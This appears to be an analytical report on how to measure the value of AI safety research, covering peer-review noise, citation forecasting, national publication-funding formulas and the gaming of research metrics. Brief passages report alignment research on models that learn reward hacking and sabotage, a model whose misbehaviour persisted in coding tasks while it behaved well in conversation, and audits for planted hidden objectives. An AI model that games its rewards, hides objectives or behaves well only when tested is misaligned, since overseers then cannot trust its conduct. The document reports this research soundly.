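The fund's strategy makes average scores less useful. EA Funds, which runs the fund, expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organizations to absorb it, so the fund plans to make fast, early grants and accept that some will fail. If that forecast is right, a funder will care more about which programs can grow than about which small event had the lowest cost per head.

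Attempts at public rankings have remained small. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* asked whether Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, could publish rigorous evaluations of AI safety organizations. Its author had spent about 20 hours on the question and expected to write something quite different after 100. In *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, a proposal on Manifund that raised $0, Kniejski suggested comparing organizations by the people they reach, their papers and citations, and the funding they receive.

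The most likely user of the QARY is CAIS, which said in 2023 that the models had assisted its evaluations. It didn't say that it had expanded or closed any program as a result. A reader of the student evaluation asked whether CAIS had changed its portfolio because of the results or still used the approach, but nobody answered in the thread.

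## Whether high scores predict later influence

Nobody can observe how much a paper has lowered the risk of catastrophe, so an evaluator has to check a unit against a nearer outcome. The candidates are citations, use by AI developers, use in standards or law, and the opinion of experts looking back. Citations are the easiest to collect, and nearly all the large studies use them, but they only show that other researchers noticed a paper. A safety technique could be part of every company's training process and still have few citations. Experts' later opinion is closer to what a funder wants to know, but for existential risk it is still partly a forecast. For example, one commenter on *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, a forum post about which work had reduced the risk, gave a "modest chance" that interpretability research would some day reveal a serious problem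 in a trained model.

Nobody seems to have checked QARP scores against any of these outcomes. The best available evidence comes from machine learning conferences, where reviewers also score a paper's quality before its influence is known.

### The same papers, two committees

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran as chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently, and compared the decisions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021:

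| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because many papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. If borderline decisions count as agreement, the 2021 rate falls to 16%. The problem also extends beyond NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a simulation based on reviews from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, produces almost the same rate as the 2021 experiment.

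The committees agreed least about the best papers. NeurIPS selects a few percent of submissions for a talk or a "spotlight". In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Of those 54 choices, the other committee rejected 26, or 48%, compared with 51% for ordinary accepted papers. Being chosen for a talk or spotlight therefore predicted acceptance by the other committee little better than ordinary acceptance did. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the choice of talks also depends on things like broad appeal, which may be more subjective than quality. But a quality weight has to identify exceptional papers too.

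To estimate where the noise comes from, Cortes and Lawrence also modelled each 2014 score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for harshness, about half of the variation was personal opinion. The model implies that average scores from two committees of three reviewers would have a correlation of about 0.75, well above the actual 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, and the model counts their shared opinion as quality.

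### Seven years later

Agreement wouldn't have shown that the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They therefore counted each paper's later citations and measured impact as log₁₀(1 + citations), which keeps a few highly cited papers from dominating the result.

The correlation between review score and impact was 0.05 (indistinguishable from zero) for the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers that could be traced. The study concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

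*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests that the low correlation for accepted papers is probably a statistical effect, because their scores are all high and vary too little to predict much. A rough calculation suggests that this explains less than half of the gap between accepted and rejected papers. If scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepts the top quarter, and scores are equally informative throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.15 among accepted ones.

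*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) matches that figure, reporting a correlation of 0.148 for 4,920 accepted ICLR papers, so the 2014 result may have been low partly by chance. Even so, a correlation of this size means that review scores account for only about 2% of the variation in citations on a log scale. An evaluator who gives one published paper twice the weight of another because reviewers preferred it has very little reason to expect it to be more influential.

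Asking reviewers about impact directly didn't help much. The 2014 reviewers also marked whether each paper could have a major impact, and their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are also more likely to cite.

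### Better predictors than reviewers

Authors may predict which of their papers will be cited most better than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers with several submissions to ICML 2023, another machine learning conference, to rank their own papers. Over the next 16 months, the papers ranked first received an average of 20 citations, twice as many as those ranked last. Among accepted papers, the averages were 27 and 14. When Su and colleagues grouped the same authors' papers by review score instead, the averages were 26 and 18, and the difference was not statistically significant. The most-cited paper had 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, but reviewers had scored it below the authors' other submissions.

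An evaluator could ask an organization which of its papers are best and score those most carefully. The evaluator couldn't tell from the answers whether one organization's best paper is better than another's, and organizations might be less candid if a grant depended on their answers. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

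In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) studied a different kind of influence, using 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. The main measure, disruptiveness, compares the research that led to a paper with the research that followed it, and is high when the two are far apart. Its correlation with review scores was within 0.005 of zero, and accepted and rejected papers were equally disruptive on average. Problems with the measure limit what these results show about reviewers. It uses only citations between ICLR papers, covers 62% of the submissions, and puts an award-winning paper on diffusion models, a method for generating images, at the 26th percentile.

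AI models do much better than review scores on some tests. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. GPT-5.4 was right 81.6% of the time, and SciJudge, a smaller model they trained for the task, 82.7%. SciJudge did equally well on papers published after its training period.

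These pairs were fairly easy because one paper in each had significantly more citations than the other. *FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) set the harder task of ranking papers within three narrow subfields by a mixture of citations, software popularity and media attention. Leading language models and SciJudge did poorly. The paper's own system, which tracks where each subfield is heading, reached a rank correlation of slightly over 0.5, equivalent to picking the higher-ranked of two random papers about two thirds of the time. A funder could probably use such tools to separate likely successes from likely failures, but choosing between two good proposals on the same topic is more like the task in *FAME*.

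Two further results show how reported accuracy can mislead. *ReviewGuard* (2026) compares ratings with citation counts rescaled to run from 1 to 10. The mean squared error is 29.2 for human ratings and 24.7 for the paper's model. Both do worse than rating every paper 5.5, which would give an error of at most 20.25. *LLM4Impact* (2026) predicts citations with a model that also receives each paper's authors, institution and venue. This is sensible for forecasting citations, since famous authors get more of them, but a quality weight based on such forecasts would partly reward fame.

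### Sixty junior researchers

An ability weight is a forecast about a person, and the evidence that such forecasts are accurate is much thinner. The audit of talent programs cites ratings of 60 junior safety researchers from LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. The anonymous senior researcher who supplied them made both the "initial" and the later ratings after the fact. The initial ratings were therefore guesses about how promising each person had seemed when they first met, rather than forecasts, and knowing how people turned out probably pulled them towards the later ratings. The rater also warned against taking the results too seriously.

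The mean change of 0.05 points shows only that the rater was neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average. Someone who gave everybody the same rating could achieve that too. What matters for an ability weight is the correlation between the two ratings, which the published figures don't include but which depends on how widely the ratings were spread:

**variance of the change = 2 × variance of the ratings × (1 − correlation)**

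Most of the ratings were between 5 and 8, and the changes between the two sets had a standard deviation of 1.37. If both sets of ratings were evenly spread over those four values, the correlation between them would be about 0.25. If each set had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correlation would be about 0.58.

Suppose a junior researcher seems ten times as able as the average, which is the weight CAIS gave its hypothetical PhD student. An evaluator should move that estimate towards the average, because raters tend to overestimate the people who look best to them. If ability follows a bell curve on a log scale and early impressions are equally spread out, the researcher will typically be about twice as able as the average if impressions and ability have a correlation of 0.25, and about four times as able if it is 0.58. A few will do far better, which raises the expected value, but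 the rater had not spotted the two who did best. A weight for a whole cohort is therefore much safer than one for an individual.

### What developers and regulators use

Adoption by AI developers is closer to risk reduction than citations are. Inoculation prompting is a recent example of such adoption. Models sometimes learn to cheat on their training tasks (reward hacking), which can lead to wider misbehaviour such as sabotage. With inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, which makes cheating less likely to lead to other misbehaviour. According to *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a blog post about an Anthropic paper of the same name, the company already uses the technique to train Claude.

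Even here, the credit one paper deserves is hard to estimate. Anthropic notes that other researchers studied the technique at the same time, and that one group proposed its name. If any one group's work would have been enough to get the technique adopted, each paper made little counterfactual difference. Anthropic also ran its own tests of the technique, and developers may adopt their own research more readily than equally good work by outsiders.

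Most adoption of safety research is harder to trace. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) reports that developers almost never release the reward models and evaluation pipelines behind their safety claims, or the protocols behind their red-teaming summaries. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety sections of model cards often contain general warnings without naming any evaluation protocol, and that their use of safety terms depends more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Counting mentions of papers in such documents would mostly show which companies write detailed documentation. A paper with no mentions could still be in use at several companies.

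Benchmarks are easier to trace, because a developer who reports a score has to name the test. Regulators can also use them as evidence. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) groups benchmark results by the risks listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, and cites earlier work that found substantial gaps in what existing benchmarks cover. A benchmark that filled one of these gaps might matter a great deal to regulators even if few papers cited it. But including a benchmark on a dashboard shows only that someone could use it as evidence.

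Policy documents have a similar limitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several papers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. But its reference list has more than a thousand entries, so being on it is weak evidence of influence. It would be much stronger evidence if regulators added a requirement to a standard because of a particular paper.

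### Research that works and research that people approve of

*How do we know that good research is good* (Ruby, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for calling research good. People may have used it to achieve something they wanted, or respected researchers may agree that it is good. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent AI, so Ruby argues that praise for alignment research is only a shared prediction that it will help.

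Ruby compares this process to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. Researchers gain respect when others praise their work, and their own praise then counts for more. Suppose two leading figures like a paper and eight other researchers don't. With equal votes the paper loses 8 to 2, but if each leading figure's opinion counts five times, it wins 10 to 8. Its author then gains respect and has more say about the next paper. Ruby thinks this may be the best system available without direct feedback, but that it gets worse as people defer more to others instead of judging for themselves.

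A commenter objected that consensus doesn't have to depend on status. If people multiply 67 by 23 in their heads and get different answers, anyone can ask to see the working, and a convincing argument will settle the matter. The commenter thought alignment researchers should reach agreement the same way, and that relying on reputation was a failure. Ruby partly conceded the point. The peer review experiments suggest that arguments about a paper's merits are rarely so decisive.

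Experiments can show that a safety technique changes a model's behaviour, which seems to give empirical safety research direct feedback. Ruby argues that this change isn't the outcome that matters, and that its relevance to superintelligent AI is still a prediction.

A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* discussed an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while others with more access succeeded. Since the researchers knew the right answer, nobody's reputation affected the result. The exercise directly validated the auditing methods, at least for objectives that researchers plant on purpose.

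The other example shows how such a test can mislead. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on an Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat and sabotage. Standard training with human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training worked.

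So Ruby's distinction holds for the final goal but is too sharp for the intermediate steps. Experiments can show that a method works under stated conditions, which is part of what a quality weight should measure. The relevance weight should reflect whether those conditions resemble the dangerous case, and that judgment still depends on agreement and on who is asked. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the AI professor David Krueger as saying that, until quite recently, most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe", so a panel of them would have given nearly every paper in the field a low weight.

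Where experiments are possible, they are much more informative than prior approval. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested predictions of which of two research ideas would perform better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, a specially trained system was right 64.4% of the time and easily beat 25 human experts.

### Why a few papers decide the total

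Influence is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few papers have far more than the rest. Errors in the weights therefore matter more than they would if papers were roughly equal in value, because overestimates and underestimates would then tend to cancel. The 1,527 papers in Su and colleagues' sample had 14.7 citations on average, but about half had 4 or fewer. The 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 1.4% of the sample, received over a fifth of all citations.

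Research value may be even more concentrated. If values follow a bell curve on a log scale, the share of the total that comes from the best papers depends on the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation | Share from the top 1% | Share from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 12% | 45% |
| One order of magnitude | 49% | 85% |

With the wider spread, an organization that publishes 20 typical papers has an 18% chance of producing at least one from the top 1%. Two equally capable organizations can therefore have very different totals by luck.

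The total also depends heavily on how the evaluator scores the best paper. Suppose 19 papers are worth 0.1 QARPs each and one is worth 5, for a total of 6.9. If the evaluator scores the best paper at half its true value, the total falls by 36%. Halving the other 19 scores reduces it by only 14%. Evaluators therefore need to be most accurate about exceptional papers, but the 2021 committees agreed little on which papers those were.

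A single work can account for most of a group's total value. If the 15 works in Sempere's 2022 comparison were evenly spaced on a log scale, the top one would make up 57% of the total with Moorhouse's range and 87% with Leech's.

### A test that a unit could fail

A useful test has to allow for the possibility that the unit ranks papers correctly but gets the ratios wrong. It could work like this:

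1. Collect several hundred new papers, including obscure ones, and have two teams score them independently. Publish the scores before anyone knows what the papers led to.
2. Record simple alternatives for comparison, such as the authors' past citations and the ranking that a language model gives.
3. After three to five years, ask developers and standards bodies which papers they used. Have experts who haven't seen the scores judge how much each use mattered.
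4. Compare the scores with the outcomes separately for each topic, so that disagreement about relevance weights doesn't affect the result.

The unit would fail if the authors' past citations predicted the outcomes equally well. Its scores also couldn't be meaningfully added if the ratios between them were badly wrong. Suppose 100 papers score about 0.1, another 100 score about 1, and developers adopt 4 from the lower group. If adopted papers are about equally useful and the scores are proportional to value, developers should adopt about 40 from the higher group. If they adopt only 8, the order may be right, but the higher group's papers are worth twice as much as the lower group's instead of ten times, so every total that combines the two groups would be wrong.

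The best papers need a separate check because they make up so much of the value. The evaluator could take the ten most influential papers and count how many had scores in the top tenth. About one would score that high by chance, so a count of only one or two would not show that the unit can identify such papers.

A trial run on older papers would be quicker. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* collected 521 papers and posts, published from 2019 to 2025, from three reviews of the field. These could serve as a starting list, but the reviews may have missed work that nobody noticed, and human raters would already know which papers became famous. An AI model whose training data ended before the papers appeared could score them without that hindsight.

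QARYs need a different test because they forecast labour. Following participants' careers would test the predictions about their jobs and research topics. To test the ability weights, a program would record each participant's weight on entry, then have people who don't know the weights rate the participants' later research. If participants with a weight of 10 did only two or three times as much good work per year as those with a weight of 1, the program should lower the weight of 10 to match.

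## What happens when papers are rewarded or become cheap

A research unit might predict influence well until funders start paying by the unit. Researchers then have a reason to produce whatever raises the score, even if it does nothing to reduce risk. No AI safety funder appears to pay this way, so the closest evidence comes from governments that have tied university funding to counts or grades of research.

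### Australia paid by the paper

In 1995, Australia added publication counts to the formula that divided research money among its universities. In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, Butler (2004) explains that an article, book chapter or conference paper came to count as one unit and a book as five, regardless of quality, so every quality weight was in effect 1. A unit earned a university A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002.

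Butler sorted scientific journals into quarters by how often researchers cited their articles, then compared Australian universities' share of the world's papers in 1989–93 and 1996–2000. The growth rates below are Butler's. The other columns are an invented example that applies them to a university with 100 papers in each group:

| Journals | Growth | Citations per paper | Papers before | Papers after |
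|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | 28% | 8 | 100 | 128 |
| Second quarter | 15% | 4 | 100 | 115 |
| Third quarter | 55% | 2 | 100 | 155 |
| Least cited quarter | 100% | 1 | 100 | 200 |

The university's papers increase by 50% and its citations by 33%, so citations per paper fall by 11%. A funder who pays a fixed price per paper would pay 50% more for 33% more citations.

Butler had good reasons to blame the formula. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organization weren't subject to it, and their output showed no similar jump. University staff numbers grew no faster than before, and newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers.

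The evidence that quality fell is weaker. Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. Publication counts only entered the formula two years later, so they can't have caused that drop, although the gap with ninth place kept widening.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with data covering a longer period and concluded that both the quantity and the quality of Australian research had risen. They argued that any effect the funding had on quality was positive. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied that output in high-impact journals had also grown, but more slowly, and that a paper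 in a low-impact journal isn't necessarily bad.

This reply weakens the case that the policy did harm. If the extra papers in minor journals were useful and took few resources to produce, Australia gained from them even if the average fell. The two sides may also have been using measures that move in opposite directions. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (Gareev and Peker, 2023) found that in Russian regions from 2009 to 2021, higher output went with a smaller share of papers in top journals but, over most of the range of output, with more citations per paper. These are correlations, so they don't show the effect of a funding formula.

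### Norway's two levels

Norway introduced its own formula a decade later, and its designers knew about the Australian results (Schneider, *Publications or Citations*). Committees sort journals and publishers into two levels. The upper level holds the leading ones in each field, which together publish about a fifth of the field's papers. An article earns 1 point on the lower level and 3 on the upper, split among its authors. If an upper-level article has four authors, a university with one of them gets 0.75 points.

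*Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014) found that total points rose by 82% from 2004 to 2012. Citation impact stayed about the same, and there was no sign that researchers were cutting their findings into smaller papers. Most of the growth came from people who had published little before. The evaluation reports that the number of publishing researchers nearly tripled, while points per publishing researcher fell by 9%. These figures don't quite fit together, because an 82% rise in total points and a 9% fall in points per researcher imply that the number of researchers only doubled.

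It is also unclear how much of the growth the formula caused. Norway spent much more on research over the same period, and the number of papers in a major international index was already rising before the formula began. Points grew faster than resources, so money explains only part of the increase.

Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) compared Australia and Norway in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* and found no shift towards the lowest-impact journals in Norway, which suggests that even a crude quality weight can help. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) objects that the comparison's own evidence contradicts its conclusion that the Norwegian model performed better. If van den Besselaar and colleagues are right about Australia, its system did no damage that Norway's extra points could have prevented.

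A weaker incentive in Norway can't explain the difference. Norway's points decided about 2% of university funding, while Australia's counts decided less than 1% of universities' operating grants in 1996, according to a rough calculation from Butler's figures.

The Norwegian formula's designers meant it for whole institutions and warned against using it to judge individuals, but universities set targets for individual researchers. Professors in the humanities also earned about two and a half times as many points as professors in medicine, mainly because the formula split points among authors and medical papers have more of them. A QARP total that divides each paper among its authors could disadvantage large experimental teams in the same way.

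Norway stopped paying universities for publication points in 2025, according to Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024). Preliminary figures from the University of Bergen show little change so far, with 1.40 points per academic post in 2025 compared with 1.38 in 2024 (UiB, 2026). The rate had already fallen from 1.61 in 2021, before the payments ended. One university's first year is too little to judge by, especially since many of the 2025 papers were probably under way before the change.

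### The UK pays for grades

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade research from one to four stars. Research England, a public funding agency, gives four-star research four times the weight of three-star research, and gives lower grades no weight. In 2025–26 it used these weights to divide £1,265 million among universities in England.

The amount in this formula is staff, not papers. Leaving aside a supplement for London, a department's score is:

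**staff × (4 × four-star share + 1 × three-star share)**

A department with 20 staff, half its research rated four stars and 40% rated three, scores 20 × (2 + 0.4) = 48. If its staff wrote twice as many papers of the same quality, the score would still be 48. If the extra papers lowered the grades, the score would fall.

There is little evidence about the effect on quality. *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015) cites an analysis in which the UK's citation impact rose between 1991 and 2008 and overtook that of the United States, almost entirely because of the sciences. The UK's research assessments in those years predated the REF, and many other things could have raised citations over 17 years. The paper argues that the assessments had undesirable effects on research.

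Giving a grade zero weight can move much more money than changing the ratio between grades, as a current dispute over REF funding shows. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3\* outputs* (2025), raising the ratio between four-star and three-star work from 4:1 to 5:1 would move £8 million a year to the Russell Group, 24 research-intensive universities. Paying nothing for three-star work would move £50 million. Robert Van de Noort, who heads the University of Reading, warned against ending three-star funding because many of the REF's best examples of practical impact come from three-star research. He said four-star work is often too fundamental to have such impact.

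### Rating use as well as rigour

Research Quality Plus tries to give practical research its due by rating rigour and use separately. Canada's International Development Research Centre, which funds research on problems in poorer countries, developed it. Lebel and McLean, in *Research Quality Plus*, describe four dimensions:

- **Integrity:** how rigorous the methods are.
- **Legitimacy:** how well the work fits local needs and knowledge, and how it handles possible harm.
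- **Importance:** how original and relevant it is.
- **Positioning for use:** whether the findings are timely, accessible and practical enough for someone to act on.

Reviewers rate each dimension on an eight-point scale with written descriptions of the levels. They base their ratings partly on interviews with the intended users. For an AI safety paper, reviewers might ask developers whether they could run the proposed test on their own models.

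In the first trial, specialists rated 170 studies, and the more rigorous ones were also much better positioned for use. This is some evidence against a trade-off between the two, but the same reviewers rated both, so a good general impression of a study could have raised both scores. The centre had also funded the projects and judged them by its own priorities. Lebel and McLean acknowledge this. They estimate that the method takes almost twice as much time and money as asking two or three experts for their opinions.

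The ratings aren't additive, and positioning for use measures only preparation, so a well-positioned study may still find no users.

In one of the projects, researchers at the Geophysical Institute of Peru mapped the areas of a farming valley most vulnerable to climate change. Local officials needed the results, so the researchers published quickly in working papers, reports and a Spanish-language book, and the work informed local policy. It rated highly on Research Quality Plus but would add little or nothing to a count of articles in leading journals.

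### Work that leaves no paper

AI safety has many similar cases. How much of this work a unit includes depends on whether the evaluator counts papers or labour:

| Work | Counting papers | Counting research years |
|---|---|---|
| Policy advice | Nothing, unless it becomes a paper | Nothing |
| Research tools | Only the paper describing the tool | The engineer's time, at a tenth of a scientist's |
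| Mentoring | Nothing for the mentor | The student's extra work, if the evaluator credits the mentor |
| Negative results | Only those that researchers write up | All the time spent |
| Unpublished research in companies | Nothing | All the time spent |

Counting years captures more, but it can get the amounts badly wrong. Suppose an engineer spends a year building software that saves 100 safety researchers 5% of their time over the following year. The software adds the equivalent of 5 research years, but CAIS's role weights count the engineer's year as 0.1. *Science of science* (2022) similarly argues that a university may sensibly hire someone who doesn't publish but maintains critical infrastructure that raises everyone else's output.

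Negative results are valuable mainly when other people hear about them. If ten teams would each spend three months on the same dead end, the first team can save the other nine a total of 27 months by publishing its failure. For publishing, the team gets little credit under a paper count if the paper looks unimpressive, and no extra credit under a count of years.

Counting years can overvalue secret research inside companies, which is the opposite of the problem with policy advice. If three companies each spend a year discovering the same flaw in a training method and none publishes, the total is three research years for one finding. The work may still matter a great deal if those companies build the most dangerous models, but neither the number of papers nor the number of years would show that.

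Sempere tried to include such work with a multiplier for an organization's value outside its papers. If a funder paid according to that multiplier, organizations would have a reason to exaggerate benefits that nobody else can see.

### Splitting one result into three papers

Organizations can also raise their scores without doing any different research. Suppose one researcher has a result that would make a single excellent paper, worth 1 QARP, and publishes it as three smaller papers instead:

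| Scoring rule | One paper | Three papers |
|---|---|---|
| Australian count | 1 | 3 |
| Norwegian points, if the parts go to lower-level journals | 3 | 3 |
| Norwegian points, if the parts go to upper-level journals | 3 | 9 |
| UK weight for the researcher, if the grade falls from four stars to three | 4 | 1 |
| QARPs, if each part scores 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| QARPs, if each part scores one third | 1 | 1 |

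The finding is the same in every row. With QARPs, splitting it into three papers raises the score unless the average quality weight falls to a third or less. In Norway's system, three lower-level papers earn the same 3 points as one higher-level paper, but four would earn 4.

Raters may not lower the weights enough, because each part has its own introduction, method and conclusion and can look like a respectable paper on its own. Coarse scales can make this worse. On a scale with tenfold steps, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, a third is closer to 1 than to 0.1 in ratio terms. A rater who picks the nearest level would give each of the three parts a full point, for a total of 3, the same as the Australian count. If the researcher splits the result into four, each part rounds down to 0.1 and the total drops to 0.4.

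The simplest solution is to score the result once, however many papers report it. An evaluator can still give a second paper some credit if it contains something new or reaches different readers.

### When AI systems write the papers

Splitting takes some effort, but AI systems can produce entire papers at very little cost. Submissions were already growing fast. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 21,575 for its main track in 2025, though the field grew so much that AI writing can explain only part of the increase. AI may have affected reviews sooner than papers. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detection software, estimated in November 2025 that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 but only about 1% of the submitted papers.

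Any scale that gives every paper a value above zero can overrate very cheap papers, because their values add up. Suppose an AI system writes papers for $20 each, so $1 million buys 50,000. If an evaluator values each at 0.1 mQARPs, the same as a thoughtful comment on Sempere's scale, the total is 5 QARPs. Sempere valued the papers that an AI safety organization produced at 0.2 to 1 QARP per $1 million. The AI system would score 5 to 25 times as high for the same money, even though its papers might make the field worse off. If someone spent ten minutes on each paper before deciding to ignore it, the field would lose about four years of research labour.

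The counterfactual weight removes much of the problem when the papers are good. If anyone else could use an AI system to produce the same paper a month later, the paper's counterfactual weight is only about 0.02 at CAIS's 20% discount rate. A group deserves more credit if it chose a question that others would have missed, or ran an experiment that others couldn't afford. But evaluators would have to judge how soon AI systems would have made each discovery without the group, which is very hard when those systems improve every few months.

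Organizations can also game AI raters. Suppose an organization has access to the AI rater that its funder uses, and the rater's errors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. It generates 100 versions of a paper worth 0.1 QARPs and submits the one that scores highest. If the errors are independent across versions, the submitted version will typically score about 18 times its true value, or 1.8 QARPs. A second rater would bring the estimate back to around 0.1, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first's.

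Research years have a different problem, because they count only human labour. Suppose two groups each employ ten average scientists on the reference topic for a year. The first spends $2 million. The second spends $5 million, including $3 million on AI agents that make its scientists five times as productive:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| QARYs | 10 | 10 |
| QARYs per $1 million | 5 | 2 |
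| Output, in years of unaided work | 10 | 50 |
| Output per $1 million | 5 | 10 |

The second group is twice as cost-effective, but QARYs make it look less than half as good. An evaluator could give AI labour its own role weight, but hours are a poor measure of it because one system can run as thousands of copies. A better approach would be to estimate how much human research a dollar of computing replaces on a particular task, and to update the estimate often.

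The reference item also changes as AI improves. If an average scientist with AI tools now does twice as much as one did in 2023, when CAIS built its models, a QARY from this year is worth two from 2023. Someone who added a new program to CAIS's 2023 table without converting the units would undervalue it by half.

### When quality weights stop volume-chasing

Quality weights are meant to prevent all this. Australia's formula had none. If an evaluator gives worthless papers a weight of zero, even a thousand of them add nothing to the total. This defense of research units is right in principle, and Norway's experience gives it some support.

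The weights have to fall as fast as the number of papers rises. That requires a scale that reaches zero, or goes below it for papers that waste readers' time, and raters who read the work and recognise when several papers report one result. Using journal levels instead takes less work, but authors can aim for the easiest journal on each level. Authors have less control over citations, but Schneider notes that citations take years to accumulate and tend to favour researchers who are already well known.

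Raters can't read every paper carefully if the number of papers is unlimited. Sempere's group spent at least about three hours on each grant. At three hours a paper, one person would need 75 years to rate the paper mill's output.

A funder could instead count only each organization's best results, such as one per $1 million of budget. An extra weak paper would then add nothing, and raters would have time to read the papers submitted. An organization with 50 papers and a $5 million budget would submit five, which would probably account for a large share of its total value if it chose perfectly. But organizations choose imperfectly, and a limit favours those whose value comes from one major discovery over those that produce many modest but useful results.
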